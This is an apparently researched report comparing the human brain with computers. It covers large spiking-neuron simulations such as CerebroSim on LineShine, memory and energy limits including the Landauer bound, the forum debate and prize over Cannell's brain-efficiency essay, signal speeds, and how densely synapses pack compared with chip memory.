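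They ran that network on up to 1,024 GPUs. To estimate larger cases, they had a few GPUs build only their share of a network too big for those GPUs to run. Hackaday's *The Challenges Of Simulating A Human Brain On A Supercomputer* (2026) reports that, by this estimate, all of Leonardo Booster, the Italian supercomputer they used, could hold about 3.5 × 10^13 connections. Golosio and colleagues expect JUPITER, a larger machine in Germany, to reach 20 billion neurons and 10^14 connections, roughly the size of the human cortex. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* reports that researchers at Jülich have since shown that a network of this size could run on JUPITER.

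### CerebroSim and the unused 99%

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that ranked first in the Top500 in June 2026. They used 18,432 of its 22,680 nodes, each a separate computer with its own processors and memory. The simulation sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, or about 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The nodes it used have a combined theoretical peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s (120.6 teraflop/s each), so it used about 1.1% of their arithmetic capacity.

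Some other programs run much closer to the same machine's peak speed. LineShine reached 2.198 exaflop/s on HPL, a benchmark made of dense, regular arithmetic. That is roughly 80% of its theoretical peak, according to *China just built the world's most powerful supercomputer* (Maruccia, 2026). A prize-winning chemistry program reached 58.9%, according to *Chinese Team Wins 2026 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). But on HPCG, which tests memory and data movement, LineShine reached only 22 petaflop/s, still the best score of any machine in the ranking, according to *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (ITPro, 2026). CerebroSim's rate is close to the HPCG result, so 1% of peak is probably normal for this kind of work and not a sign of careless programming.

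One obstacle is that the messages are small. Each node ran 16 processes (separate running copies of the program), each simulating its own share of the neurons. When neurons fire, their process must send a message to every other process that holds a receiving neuron, which on average is about 19,000 of the 295,000 processes. Few neurons fire in any one time step, so the average message is only 357 bytes. Network links typically approach full speed only with packets of four to eight kilobytes. If eight kilobytes is the standard, sending 357 bytes at a time would use about 4.4% of a link's capacity.

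CerebroSim avoids much of this by bundling messages bound in the same direction and sending them to a relay. The relay unpacks the bundle, keeps the messages for its own neurons and regroups the rest for the next stage. A spike in the model takes 76 time steps on average to have its effect, so the program sends spikes early, and most can travel while the processors do other work. The usual method sends every spike to every process, and each process then discards most of what it receives. Bundling and early sending improved overall performance by 59% to 262% over that method.

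Once the traffic is reduced, the network explains little of the remaining shortfall. Feng and colleagues also ran a smaller simulation on 144 nodes, where the program sustained 0.21 petaflop/s. That is only 1.2% of what 144 nodes can do, so a machine with 128 times as many nodes did almost as well per node. Most of the loss must therefore occur inside each node, where memory is the limit. The records for one neuron's outgoing synapses are stored together, but the receiving neurons are scattered across memory. The program also does very little arithmetic for each item it fetches, so the arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data.

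The network limits a simulation more when engineers spread it over more nodes to speed it up. A half-brain version of CerebroSim kept 93% of its efficiency when spread from 2,304 to 9,216 nodes, but only 71% at 18,432, because each node then had too little computation to fill the time spent on communication. Efforts to reach real time by adding nodes will run into the same problem.

The paper doesn't show how far CerebroSim is from real time. The main computation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, or about 48 minutes, but Feng and colleagues don't state how much brain activity it covered. The FLOP/s figure falls within Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17, but it can't be used to work out the simulation's speed, because a program can sustain that rate whether one simulated second takes a minute or an hour.

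### Simple neurons and random connections

CerebroSim uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are among the simplest spiking models. Each neuron adds up its inputs, drifts back towards its resting voltage between them, and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. It has no dendrites, and random background input represents everything else that might affect a cell.

The model's connections are statistical, so none corresponds to a particular synapse in a real brain. Feng and colleagues distributed neurons among about 20,000 small blocks of tissue in proportion to each block's volume of grey matter, as measured by brain scans. They used a second type of scan, which tracks how water diffuses along nerve fibres, to set the likelihood that one block connects to another. The program then drew individual connections at random to fit those likelihoods, and drew their weights and delays from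 a bell curve. The network averages only about 1,160 synapses per neuron, near the bottom of the textbook range of 1,000 to 10,000.

The model also can't learn, because its weights never change. Feng and colleagues say they left out plasticity because biologists don't yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain. Their sample results show the firing of 5,638 neurons from four blocks of sensory cortex, in a normal version of the model and one that imitates epilepsy. The model performs no task. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, speaking of the work at Jülich, said that even if researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain".

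### Regenerating synapses instead of storing them

One practical advantage of random connections is that a program can regenerate them instead of storing them. A computer's random numbers come from a formula, and the same starting value, or seed, always produces the same sequence. When a neuron fires, CerebroSim can rebuild the neuron's seed from its number and a few other stored values. It then regenerates the list of target neurons, weights and delays, delivers the spike and discards the list. This saves memory but requires extra arithmetic, which suits a machine whose arithmetic units are mostly idle.

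In a test on 144 nodes that covered 0.78% of the brain's regions, a more compact index cut memory use to 65% of the ordinary amount, and regenerating synapses cut it to 21.8%. Feng and colleagues don't report this measurement for the full brain or say whether the full run regenerated its synapses. The whole-brain network needed at least 4,608 nodes with 576 gigabytes each, a total of 2.65 petabytes, or about 26 bytes per synapse. This is about what NEST had available on its GPUs, so the full run could have stored its synapses in the ordinary way.

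Regeneration would not work for a brain that remembers anything, because learning changes the weights and the formula would return the original ones every time. A program could keep a list of changed synapses, but the list would grow as the model learned and eventually need much of the memory that regeneration had saved. All 10^14 weights in a regenerated network follow from a seed and some statistics, so they contain no more information than those do. A machine that has to store a lifetime of learning in its synapses therefore needs hundreds of terabytes of storage, unless it uses fewer synapses or fewer bytes for each.

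### Earlier simulations

The table compares CerebroSim with three other simulations.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 1,160 | 18,432 nodes of LineShine |
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 | 14,012 GPUs |
| Macaque visual cortex (NEST) | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 5,900 | 32 GPUs |
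| Mouse cortex | 9 million, detailed | 26 billion | 2,900 | 145,728 nodes of Fugaku |

The Digital Brain was the first of the two human-sized models. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports that it needed 65 seconds of computing to simulate one second of brain activity when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average. It needed 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes per second and 118.8 at 30. Those firing rates are far above the 0.1 to 1 spike per second that Carlsmith considers likely, but realistic rates would not have made the simulation much faster. A straight line through the lowest and highest timings suggests that it would still need about 50 seconds even if hardly any neurons fired, presumably because the program updates every neuron at every step. At 65 times slower than real time, a model that learned from experience would need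 65 years to gain one year of experience.

Memory determined the size of this machine too. Lu and colleagues put as many neurons on each GPU as its 16 gigabytes would hold. All 14,012 GPUs together had 224 terabytes, or under five bytes per synapse, and Golosio and colleagues note that the Digital Brain doesn't store information about individual synapses. The synapse count is also uncertain, because Lu and colleagues give an average of 1,000 inputs per neuron outside the cerebellum and 100 within it, which implies about 24 trillion synapses, half their stated total. They acknowledge that real neurons may have as many as 10,000 inputs and attribute their lower number to limited memory and communication bandwidth. Their model also leaves out learning and the delays between neurons.

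The researchers compared the model with the brain of one of their own team. After they adjusted its parameters to fit his resting brain scans, the model's simulated scans correlated with the real ones at 0.93. During a task in which he rated pictures, the correlation averaged only 0.53, even though the researchers had derived the model's visual input from his scans. The resting comparison used a network of 200 million neurons instead of the full 86 billion, so it offers little evidence that brain-scale hardware was needed.

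Even the much smaller macaque model ran about 15 times slower than real time in a simulation by Golosio and colleagues. The model covers 32 areas of visual cortex, each represented by a patch of one square millimetre, and each area took up a whole GPU because of memory limits. Golosio and colleagues identify communication between nodes as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons.

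The mouse cortex simulation had far fewer neurons but modeled each in far more detail. Researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions ran it on Fugaku in 2025, using the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*, the model has 86 connected regions, and the researchers hope to use it to study how seizures and diseases such as Alzheimer's spread. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model, sees it as a sign that much larger ones are achievable.

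The simulation sustained an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s, about 2% of Fugaku's capacity. That is 8 × 10^8 FLOP/s for each of its 9 million neurons, about 2,900 times as much as CerebroSim used per neuron. The two simulations may have run at very different speeds relative to real time, so these figures don't properly compare how much computing each model needs. But simulating 86 billion neurons at the mouse model's rate would take 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s of sustained computing, 25 times LineShine's theoretical peak. Detailed models can also be extremely slow. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, cite a model of rat sensory cortex that takes about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity, some 860 times slower than real time.

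### Two hardware scenarios

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the hardware that two kinds of brain model would need. Their simplified scenario uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades smoothly after each spike. Their moderately complex scenario uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons divided into five compartments, which is probably enough to capture some of the processing in dendrites. Its synapses also weaken with repeated use and recover within seconds. Neither scenario includes lasting changes in synaptic strength, so neither model could form new long-term memories. They also warn that full biological realism might take hundreds of compartments per neuron.

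By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, a simulation of a mouse brain could run out of memory before it runs out of computing power. Each neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes, or about 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes in total. A single Blackwell Ultra GPU can do that arithmetic, but holding the data takes four to seven. If human neurons needed as much memory as mouse neurons, 86 billion of them would take up 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that simulating a human brain in the complex scenario would need a cluster close in capability to Colossus, the AI company xAI's installation of 100,000 GPUs.

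That judgment assumes that the links between chips are fast enough, which Zanichelli and colleagues concede may not be true in practice. Simulations usually update every neuron and synapse once per tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, so running in real time would require 10,000 rounds of updates per second, and the slowest chip or message would delay each round. Reading all 800 terabytes of synapse data in every round would require moving 8 × 10^18 bytes per second. The fast memory in CerebroSim's 18,432 nodes can deliver about 1.5 × 10^17 bytes per second in total, less than a fiftieth of that.

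Reading a synapse only when a spike arrives, as most neuromorphic chips do, would cut the traffic to about 8 × 10^14 bytes per second at one spike per second. Zanichelli and colleagues think this could make real-time emulation of a human brain possible in the not-too-distant future, though at first only on large clusters. The saving in memory traffic would be smaller than these totals suggest because the remaining reads are short and scattered. CerebroSim, which already looks up synapses only for neurons that have fired, reached just 1% of its peak.

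### Arithmetic has outgrown memory

Ordinary hardware development has made the imbalance worse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that over the past two decades, peak arithmetic speed grew by a factor of about 3 every two years, memory bandwidth by 1.6, and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4. Over twenty years, these rates compound to growth of about 59,000-fold in arithmetic speed, 110-fold in memory bandwidth and 29-fold in link bandwidth. Engineers call the resulting gap the memory wall.

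Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Japan's Earth Simulator had 41 teraflop/s and 10 terabytes of memory in 2004. El Capitan, the American machine that led the Top500 before LineShine, has 1.74 exaflop/s and 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, so speed grew about 42,000-fold and memory only 540-fold. Memory per FLOP/s fell from about 0.24 bytes to 0.003.

A brain-sized network needs much more memory relative to its arithmetic speed. If its synapses take up 800 terabytes and it runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith considers more likely than not to be enough, it needs 0.8 bytes of memory for each FLOP/s. A machine with El Capitan's ratio of memory to arithmetic speed and just enough memory for the synapses would have about 260 times as much arithmetic speed as the network could use.

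## Energy per operation and signal speed

Olin-Ammentorp estimates the energy of a synaptic operation from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and its power use of about 20 watts. If neurons fire 0.7 times a second on average, the brain performs 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic operations per second. At 20 watts, that is 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule, or about 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The lower energy goes with the higher synapse count, because the same power is spread over more synapses. Lennie's lower average firing rate of 0.16 spikes per second would raise the estimate to 0.13 to 1.25 picojoules.

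This calculation divides all of the brain's power among its synapses, although Carlsmith cites loose estimates that 40% of it goes to tasks other than signalling. Sandberg (2016), *Energetics of the brain and AI*, includes a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that starts instead from the energy each event uses. One synaptic transmission takes about 100,000 molecules of ATP, or 0.01 picojoules, and one spike takes about a billion, or 100 picojoules. With 10^15 synapses and 10^11 neurons, each active once a second, transmission and spikes use 10 watts each. The total of 20 watts matches the brain's consumption but leaves nothing for keeping the cells alive, so at least one of the inputs must be too high.

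Olin-Ammentorp compares the brain with 170 AI accelerators, processors built to run neural networks. The brain performs the equivalent of 3.5 trillion operations per second per watt if it has 10^14 synapses, and ten times as many if it has 10^15. Most of the accelerators fall below the lower figure, though some that work with 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers reach or pass it. He expects the gap to narrow further over the next decade. Accelerator ratings are usually based on data arriving fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. A program such as CerebroSim, which used about 1% of its machine's arithmetic capacity, gets far fewer useful operations from each joule.

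Estimates of the power a brain-like computer would need depend on the assumed number of operations. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed that a computer with the storage and processing ability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, and that engineers would take about 120 years to bring this down to the brain's level. Sandberg divided 10 terawatts by 25 nanojoules, his average energy per operation for computers then in use, and got 4 × 10^20 operations per second, which is higher than most estimates for the brain. He also cites a graphics processor that used 0.04 nanojoules per operation. At that efficiency, a computer running at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would use 40 kilowatts. If 8-bit arithmetic is good enough, hardware that performs 3.5 trillion operations per second per watt would need less than 300 watts for the arithmetic alone at the same rate.

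### A synaptic operation is not a multiplication

The brain's 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules include delivering the spike, storing the synapse's weight and changing it, while the energy an accelerator spends on a multiplication may not include fetching the numbers. However, a synapse sometimes fails to pass a spike on, whereas a digital multiplier can take any two numbers of the right precision and return the same product every time.

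A reader's comment under *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a forum post about a contest on brain efficiency, adds that the two units describe different kinds of thing. A machine rated at a million FLOP/s can take a million pairs of numbers every second and return a million answers, but a count of synaptic operations doesn't imply any comparable ability. The brain does terribly at multiplying numbers. A person who needs two minutes to multiply two long numbers uses 2,400 joules of brain energy, while Sandberg's graphics processor used 4 × 10^-11 joules for the same task.

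Comparing the energy used for a whole task avoids the problem of units. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp finds that 12 language models running on Nvidia processors use less energy per word. The brain is also seeing, hearing and running the body while it talks, but he counts all of its energy because a person can't switch those functions off.

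The models' advantage depends on batching, or answering many users at once so that each weight fetched from memory is used for all of them. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token (a word or piece of a word) as (mb + k)/b, where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the fixed energy of loading the weights, and m is the energy each request adds. Going from one user to 100 cuts each token's share of the loading energy from k to k/100, but everyone waits longer for the next word. The brain is efficient without batching, so it avoids this delay.

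Olin-Ammentorp equates the energy a person uses in 25 years with the energy needed to train a model of 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. At 100 watts for the whole body, a person uses about 22 megawatt-hours in that time.

### The Landauer limit

Physics sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase information. A memory cell that holds either 0 or 1 has two possible states, but after someone resets it to 0 it has only one. The second law of thermodynamics rules out a fall in the total number of possible states of the cell and its surroundings, so the surroundings must gain states to make up for the loss, and they do this by absorbing heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat involved:

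E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the formula gives 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Carlsmith reports that most physicists accept the principle, and that Bérut and colleagues tested it in 2012 using a tiny particle in a trap with two resting places, one for each value of the bit.

Brains and computers both use far more than this minimum. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the energy to switch a transistor at about 10^-17 joules, citing work from 2017. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) reports that a synapse uses about 5 million kT to learn one bit. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) reports 23.28 picojoules per spike, about a quarter of Meier's figure. The table compares these with the Landauer limit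 at body temperature.

| Event | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a transistor | 10^-17 | about 3,000 |
| One synaptic transmission (Meier) | 10^-14 | about 3 million |
| Learning one bit at a synapse | 2 × 10^-14 | about 7 million |
| One synaptic operation, using all the brain's power | 3 × 10^-14 to 3 × 10^-13 | 10 million to 100 million |
| One spike | 2.3 × 10^-11 | about 8 billion |
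| One floating point operation, older graphics processor | 4 × 10^-11 | about 13 billion |

Carlsmith uses the Landauer limit to cap how many bits the brain can erase per second. Dividing 20 watts by 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit gives about 7 × 10^21. Sandberg's figure, 1.6 × 10^22, is more than twice as high because he puts the Landauer limit at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules. The formula gives that value with a base-10 logarithm instead of the natural logarithm, so he probably used the wrong logarithm.

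Carlsmith converts erasures into FLOP/s by counting the bits that ordinary arithmetic discards. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit result loses at least 8 bits, so an ideal computer running on the brain's power could perform at most 9 × 10^20 such operations per second. Known multiplier designs also erase intermediate results. Those he cites erase at least 512 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19. Current chips erase roughly one bit whenever a transistor switches, and an 8-bit multiplier has some 3,000 transistors. If each switched once per multiplication, the maximum would be about 2 × 10^18.

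These limits apply to a digital computer that uses 20 watts. They don't strictly limit the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, because a process can do difficult work without erasing anything. Carlsmith's example is factorising the product of two primes. Each product has only one pair of prime factors, so the answer contains the same information as the question, and in principle nothing has to be erased. An ordinary computer would still need a great many operations to find the factors. If the brain did much of its work in a similar way, it could erase few bits and still take many FLOP/s to imitate.

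Several experts told Carlsmith they expected the FLOP/s needed to match the brain to be far lower than the number of bits it erases per second. But Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasing bits, thought that some of the brain's processes might come close to erasing nothing. Carlsmith sides with the majority but says their better arguments don't rely very directly on Landauer's principle. This is part of why he puts the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

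How close the brain comes to the Landauer limit depends on what counts as an operation. Sandberg imagined a Hodgkin–Huxley simulation at every synapse, each requiring 1.2 million FLOP/s. With 8,000 synapses on each of 10^11 neurons, the total is about 10^21 FLOP/s. At the limit, the brain's power would allow 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second, or only seven per operation, so he concluded that synapses are fairly efficient. In the same paper he used a result from Monteforte and Wolf (2010), whose model neurons lost about one bit of information per spike. At one spike per second, 10^11 neurons lose 10^11 bits per second, which requires 3 × 10^-10 watts at the limit. The brain uses about 67 billion times as much. The second calculation is at least based on information that neurons lose, whereas the first depends on how much computation one way of simulating them requires.

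Ma and Guo claim that the brain's computing and communication use 1.26 times the Landauer minimum. They calculate a minimum of 2.37 watts from their estimate of 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, at 128 bits per operation, and compare it with about 3 watts of actual use. The ratio depends on the FLOP/s estimate, which they derived from patterns timed to the Planck scale. Their more conservative storage figure implies roughly 7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and at that rate the brain would use over 1,000 times the minimum.

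### Cannell's case that the brain is near a practical limit

Nobody knows how to build a useful conventional computer that runs at the Landauer limit, so a practical limit may be a better standard. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that the brain is within a factor of ten or so of the practical limit for a machine of its size. If he's right, hardware that matches the brain's efficiency will have little room left to improve. It could improve much further if the brain is instead a million times less efficient than it could be.

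Cannell's argument begins with reliability. Random thermal motion in a computer's parts can flip a bit that has too little energy. By his figures, a bit with 0.02 electronvolts, close to the Landauer limit at room temperature, is wrong 49% of the time. (An electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules.) At 0.1 electronvolts the error rate falls to 1%, and reliable operation takes about 1 electronvolt, or about 50 times the limit.

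Sending signals along wires takes additional energy. Cannell treats a wire as a row of segments about a nanometre long, each of which uses one bit's energy to pass a signal along. This comes to 10 to 100 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per bit per millimetre, consistent with measurements of wires on chips. He estimates that sending 10 bits a second along each of the brain's axons and dendrites would take at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

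For synapses, he assumes analog arithmetic, in which the number of charged particles that cross represents a value. Because this number fluctuates randomly, he estimates that precision equivalent to 8 bits takes about 100,000 particles. At 0.1 electronvolts per particle, the brain's synapses would need about another 0.1 to 1 watt. He compares these minimums with actual use of about 10 watts.

Both minimums look too high. At Cannell's own average of about half a spike per second, each spike would have to carry 20 bits to deliver 10 bits a second. Precision of 8 bits is also well above the 4.7 bits in Olin-Ammentorp's review. Random noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of particles, so each bit of precision lost cuts the number needed to a quarter, and 5 bits would take about one sixty-fourth as many particles as 8 bits. Cannell acknowledges that most synapses are less precise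 than 8 bits but argues that the most precise ones dominate the average.

His point about moving data is stronger. In a large graphics processor, bits travel about 3 centimetres from memory to the arithmetic units. Moving 10^15 bits of synaptic weights that far takes about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain keeps its weights in the synapses and sends only spikes over long distances, which cuts the energy spent moving data by a factor of about 10,000.

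### The replies and the prize

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by a forum member called DaemonicSigil, disputes each part of this. A reliable bit does need a high energy barrier, but a machine can in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and only kT ln 2 has to become heat. The arithmetic doesn't have to be analog either. DaemonicSigil puts the minimum for a digital 8-bit multiplication at less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 for Cannell's analog version. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

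Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which turn all the energy of a bit into heat and are the only kind people know how to build. He agreed that he should say so more consistently. His concession matters because a new invention could overcome an engineering limit on conventional machines, but almost certainly won't overcome the second law of thermodynamics.

Cannell's model of wires has problems even for conventional machines. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel found the essay impressive but couldn't judge its physics, so he posted *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, which drew more than 100 comments. Steven Byrnes, one of the eventual winners, objected to the model's division of wires into nanometre segments. If the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage everywhere along the wire rises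 almost together. No segment copies a bit from its neighbour, so no bits are erased along the wire and the Landauer limit doesn't apply there.

Ordinary cables show that Cannell's figures are not a universal minimum. A commenter under *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that 10-gigabit Ethernet sends data over 100 metres of copper with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, below Cannell's lowest figure of 10. Another commenter, spxtr, calculated that a thick coaxial cable could in theory use about 0.05, though a receiver might not be able to read such faint signals, and a cable that thick would not fit on a chip. In answer to another critic of his model, Cannell agreed that segments could be longer than a nanometre, but he thought this would require higher voltages. He also noted that his model correctly predicts the capacitance of chip wires, which determines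 how much charge they take. That may explain why his figures fit existing chips, but it doesn't show that no wire can use less energy.

Gietelink Oldenziel gave $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and a third participant, Ege Erdil. He had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, but after the contest he thought the model of wires was probably invalid. He described himself as a layman and chose winners for bringing new technical arguments, so the result isn't an expert verdict. Even so, the objections to a universal minimum are convincing. Cannell's practical observations, that moving data uses a great deal of energy and that memory should sit beside processing, don't depend on such a minimum.

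Even if the brain were as efficient as any computer could be, machines could still outperform it by using more power. One commenter compared them to an aeroplane, which travels less far per calorie than a bird but crosses the Atlantic much faster by burning far more fuel. Cannell estimated that 1,000 graphics processors could run 1,000 instances of a brain-sized network on about a megawatt, or 1 kilowatt per instance. He called that 100 times less efficient than the brain but added that human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they use. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes didn't think the dispute over wires mattered directly for the risks of AI.

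### Reversible computing

A computer can avoid the Landauer limit if it never erases anything. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) gives the example of swapping two bits, which has no minimum energy because a second swap restores the original state. An adder can work the same way if it keeps one of the two numbers along with the sum, since subtraction then recovers the other. Programmers can in principle build any computation from steps like these. The program accumulates intermediate results as it runs, but it can copy out the answer and then run backwards to clear them. Carlsmith understands the extra time and circuitry to be a fairly small multiple of what the ordinary program needs.

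Reversible hardware is much harder to build. It has to recover the energy in its signals instead of letting it turn into heat. Sandberg warns that correcting errors also takes energy, unless the machine is extremely slow and cold. Cannell said that engineers hadn't agreed on whether reversible computers were practical and that hardly anyone besides Frank was working on them.

Cooling a computer doesn't by itself save much energy on Earth. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so at the 77 kelvin of liquid nitrogen it is about a quarter of its room-temperature value. But a refrigerator must pump the heat into warmer surroundings, and even a perfect one uses enough energy to cancel the saving.

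### Switching rates and signal speeds

Neurons can fire up to hundreds of times a second, while the transistors in a processor switch billions of times a second. Signals travel along axons at about 1 to 100 metres per second, depending on the axon's thickness and insulation. Light in optical fibre travels at about 2 × 10^8 metres per second, two million times as fast as signals in the fastest axons. A signal takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds to cross 10 centimetres of brain, while light in a fibre covers the same distance in half a nanosecond.

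Most computers use their components' speed to make up for having fewer of them, so a machine with components a million times faster than neurons doesn't necessarily think a million times faster. At one multiplication per nanosecond, 70,000 to 700,000 multipliers could keep up with the brain's 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic operations per second. At 3,000 transistors each, they would need only 0.2 to 2 billion transistors. But running a model of the brain in real time would already use every multiplier at full capacity, so running it a million times faster would take a million times as many multipliers.

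Memory can limit a fast processor even more. By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, Nvidia's H100 graphics processor has 80 gigabytes of main memory and can read 3.3 terabytes per second, so reading all of it once takes 24 milliseconds. A network that fills the memory and uses every weight at every step can therefore take only about 41 steps a second, however fast the arithmetic is. Batching lets the processor advance many copies of the network during each pass through memory, but no copy runs any faster. This is why Cannell says that 1,000 graphics processors would give 1,000 minds at human speed rather than one mind at 1,000 times human speed.

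He overstates the case when he adds that a million processors would only produce more copies. When engineers spread one network over more processors, each has less memory to read, so the network runs faster until communication between them limits its speed. In Feng and colleagues' half-brain test, efficiency fell to 71% on eight times as many nodes, which is still almost a sixfold speed-up.

A neuromorphic machine could avoid both problems by giving every synapse its own circuit and memory. It would run as fast as its components allowed, but its power use would rise in proportion to its speed. At the brain's energy per operation, a copy running 1,000 times faster than the brain would use 20 kilowatts, and one running a million times faster would use 20 megawatts. The machine would have to shed all of that power as heat. Cannell suspects that the brain is slow because of these power and heat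 demands. He estimates that transistors at the brain's low voltages could still switch about a million times a second, so low voltage alone doesn't explain the brain's slowness.

Fast components help most with work that has to happen in sequence. A person can recognise about ten images a second, and a neuron needs at least a millisecond before it can fire again, so each recognition has time for perhaps 100 sequential steps. A processor running at a billion cycles per second has time for 100 million steps in the same tenth of a second. Another commenter on Cannell's essay suggested that evolution could never have found a vision algorithm that needed 1,000 sequential steps, even if it took far fewer operations overall, because brains are too slow to run it. A machine that used such an algorithm might see faster than a person while doing less total computation, but it wouldn't be copying the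 brain.

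## Packing density and heat removal

A machine's packing density is a separate question from its energy use. In *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (2024), Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues counted the synapses in a piece of cortex that surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach the tissue beneath it. They cut the sample into 5,019 slices about 34 nanometres thick, imaged each with an electron microscope and trained software to recognise synapses. The software found 149,871,669 synapses in 1.05 cubic millimetres. Manual checks showed that it had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses, which push the receiving cell towards firing, and 35% of the inhibitory ones, which hold it back, and had marked a few that weren't there. The corrected total is about 153 million, or 146 million per cubic millimetre.

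Other samples are denser. *Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain* reports 330 to 470 million synapses per cubic millimetre in one layer of tissue from one group of human brains. *Three-dimensional synaptic organization of the human hippocampal CA1 field* reports an average of 670 million in part of the hippocampus and cites 1.7 to 2.5 billion for the same region in mice. Part of the difference may arise because a small sample can avoid the blood vessels and cell bodies that take up room in a whole cubic millimetre. If the entire brain had the density of the 2024 sample, it would contain about 1.9 × 10^14 synapses, near the bottom of the usual range.

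### Transistors and memory cells in the same volume

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began volume production of its N2 process in the last quarter of 2025. The analysis firm TechInsights estimates that N2 fits 313 million transistors per square millimetre, against 238 million for Intel's 18A, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*. TrendForce reports lower figures of 236 million for N2 and 184 million for 18A. All of these figures are for the densest standard building blocks, and a real chip also contains less dense circuits.

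A density of 313 million transistors per square millimetre is not directly comparable with 146 million synapses per cubic millimetre, because the units differ and a transistor does much less than a synapse. Memory makes a fairer comparison. TSMC reports about 38 million bits per square millimetre for the densest on-chip memory in N2, which would store 8.1 million synaptic weights at Olin-Ammentorp's 4.7 bits per synapse.

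The number per cubic millimetre depends on what counts as part of the chip. The transistors and their wiring fill roughly the top hundredth of a millimetre of a silicon wafer. The rest of a standard wafer's 0.775 millimetres is plain silicon, mostly for support. A finished chip also needs a package, which the table assumes is 4 millimetres thick with twice the chip's area. For a whole rack, the table assumes 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra processors in 1.5 cubic metres and counts only their fast memory.

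| What is counted | Synaptic weights per cubic millimetre | Compared with the cortex sample |
|---|---|---|
| Human cortex, 2024 sample | 1.5 × 10^8 | 1 |
| N2 memory, circuit layer only | 8 × 10^8 | 6 times |
| N2 memory, full wafer thickness | 10^7 | 1/14 |
| N2 memory in a package | 10^6 | 1/140 |
| Rack of 72 graphics processors | 2 × 10^4 | 1/6,000 |
| Package of stacked flash memory | 3 × 10^10 | 200 times |

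The bare layer of circuitry is several times denser than cortex, but a rack is thousands of times less dense. Most of a rack's volume goes to boards, cables, power supplies and cooling.

Flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, is the exception. A flash cell is a transistor that stores data as trapped charge, and the densest kind can hold any of 16 levels of charge, or four bits, which is close to the 4.7 bits of a synapse. The Japanese memory maker Kioxia (2024) described a package of 11.5 × 13.5 × 1.5 millimetres that contains 16 chips and stores four terabytes, which is about 34 billion cells per cubic millimetre. Two hundred of these packages could store eight bytes for each of 10^14 synapses and would take up 47 cubic centimetres, less than 4% of a brain's volume.

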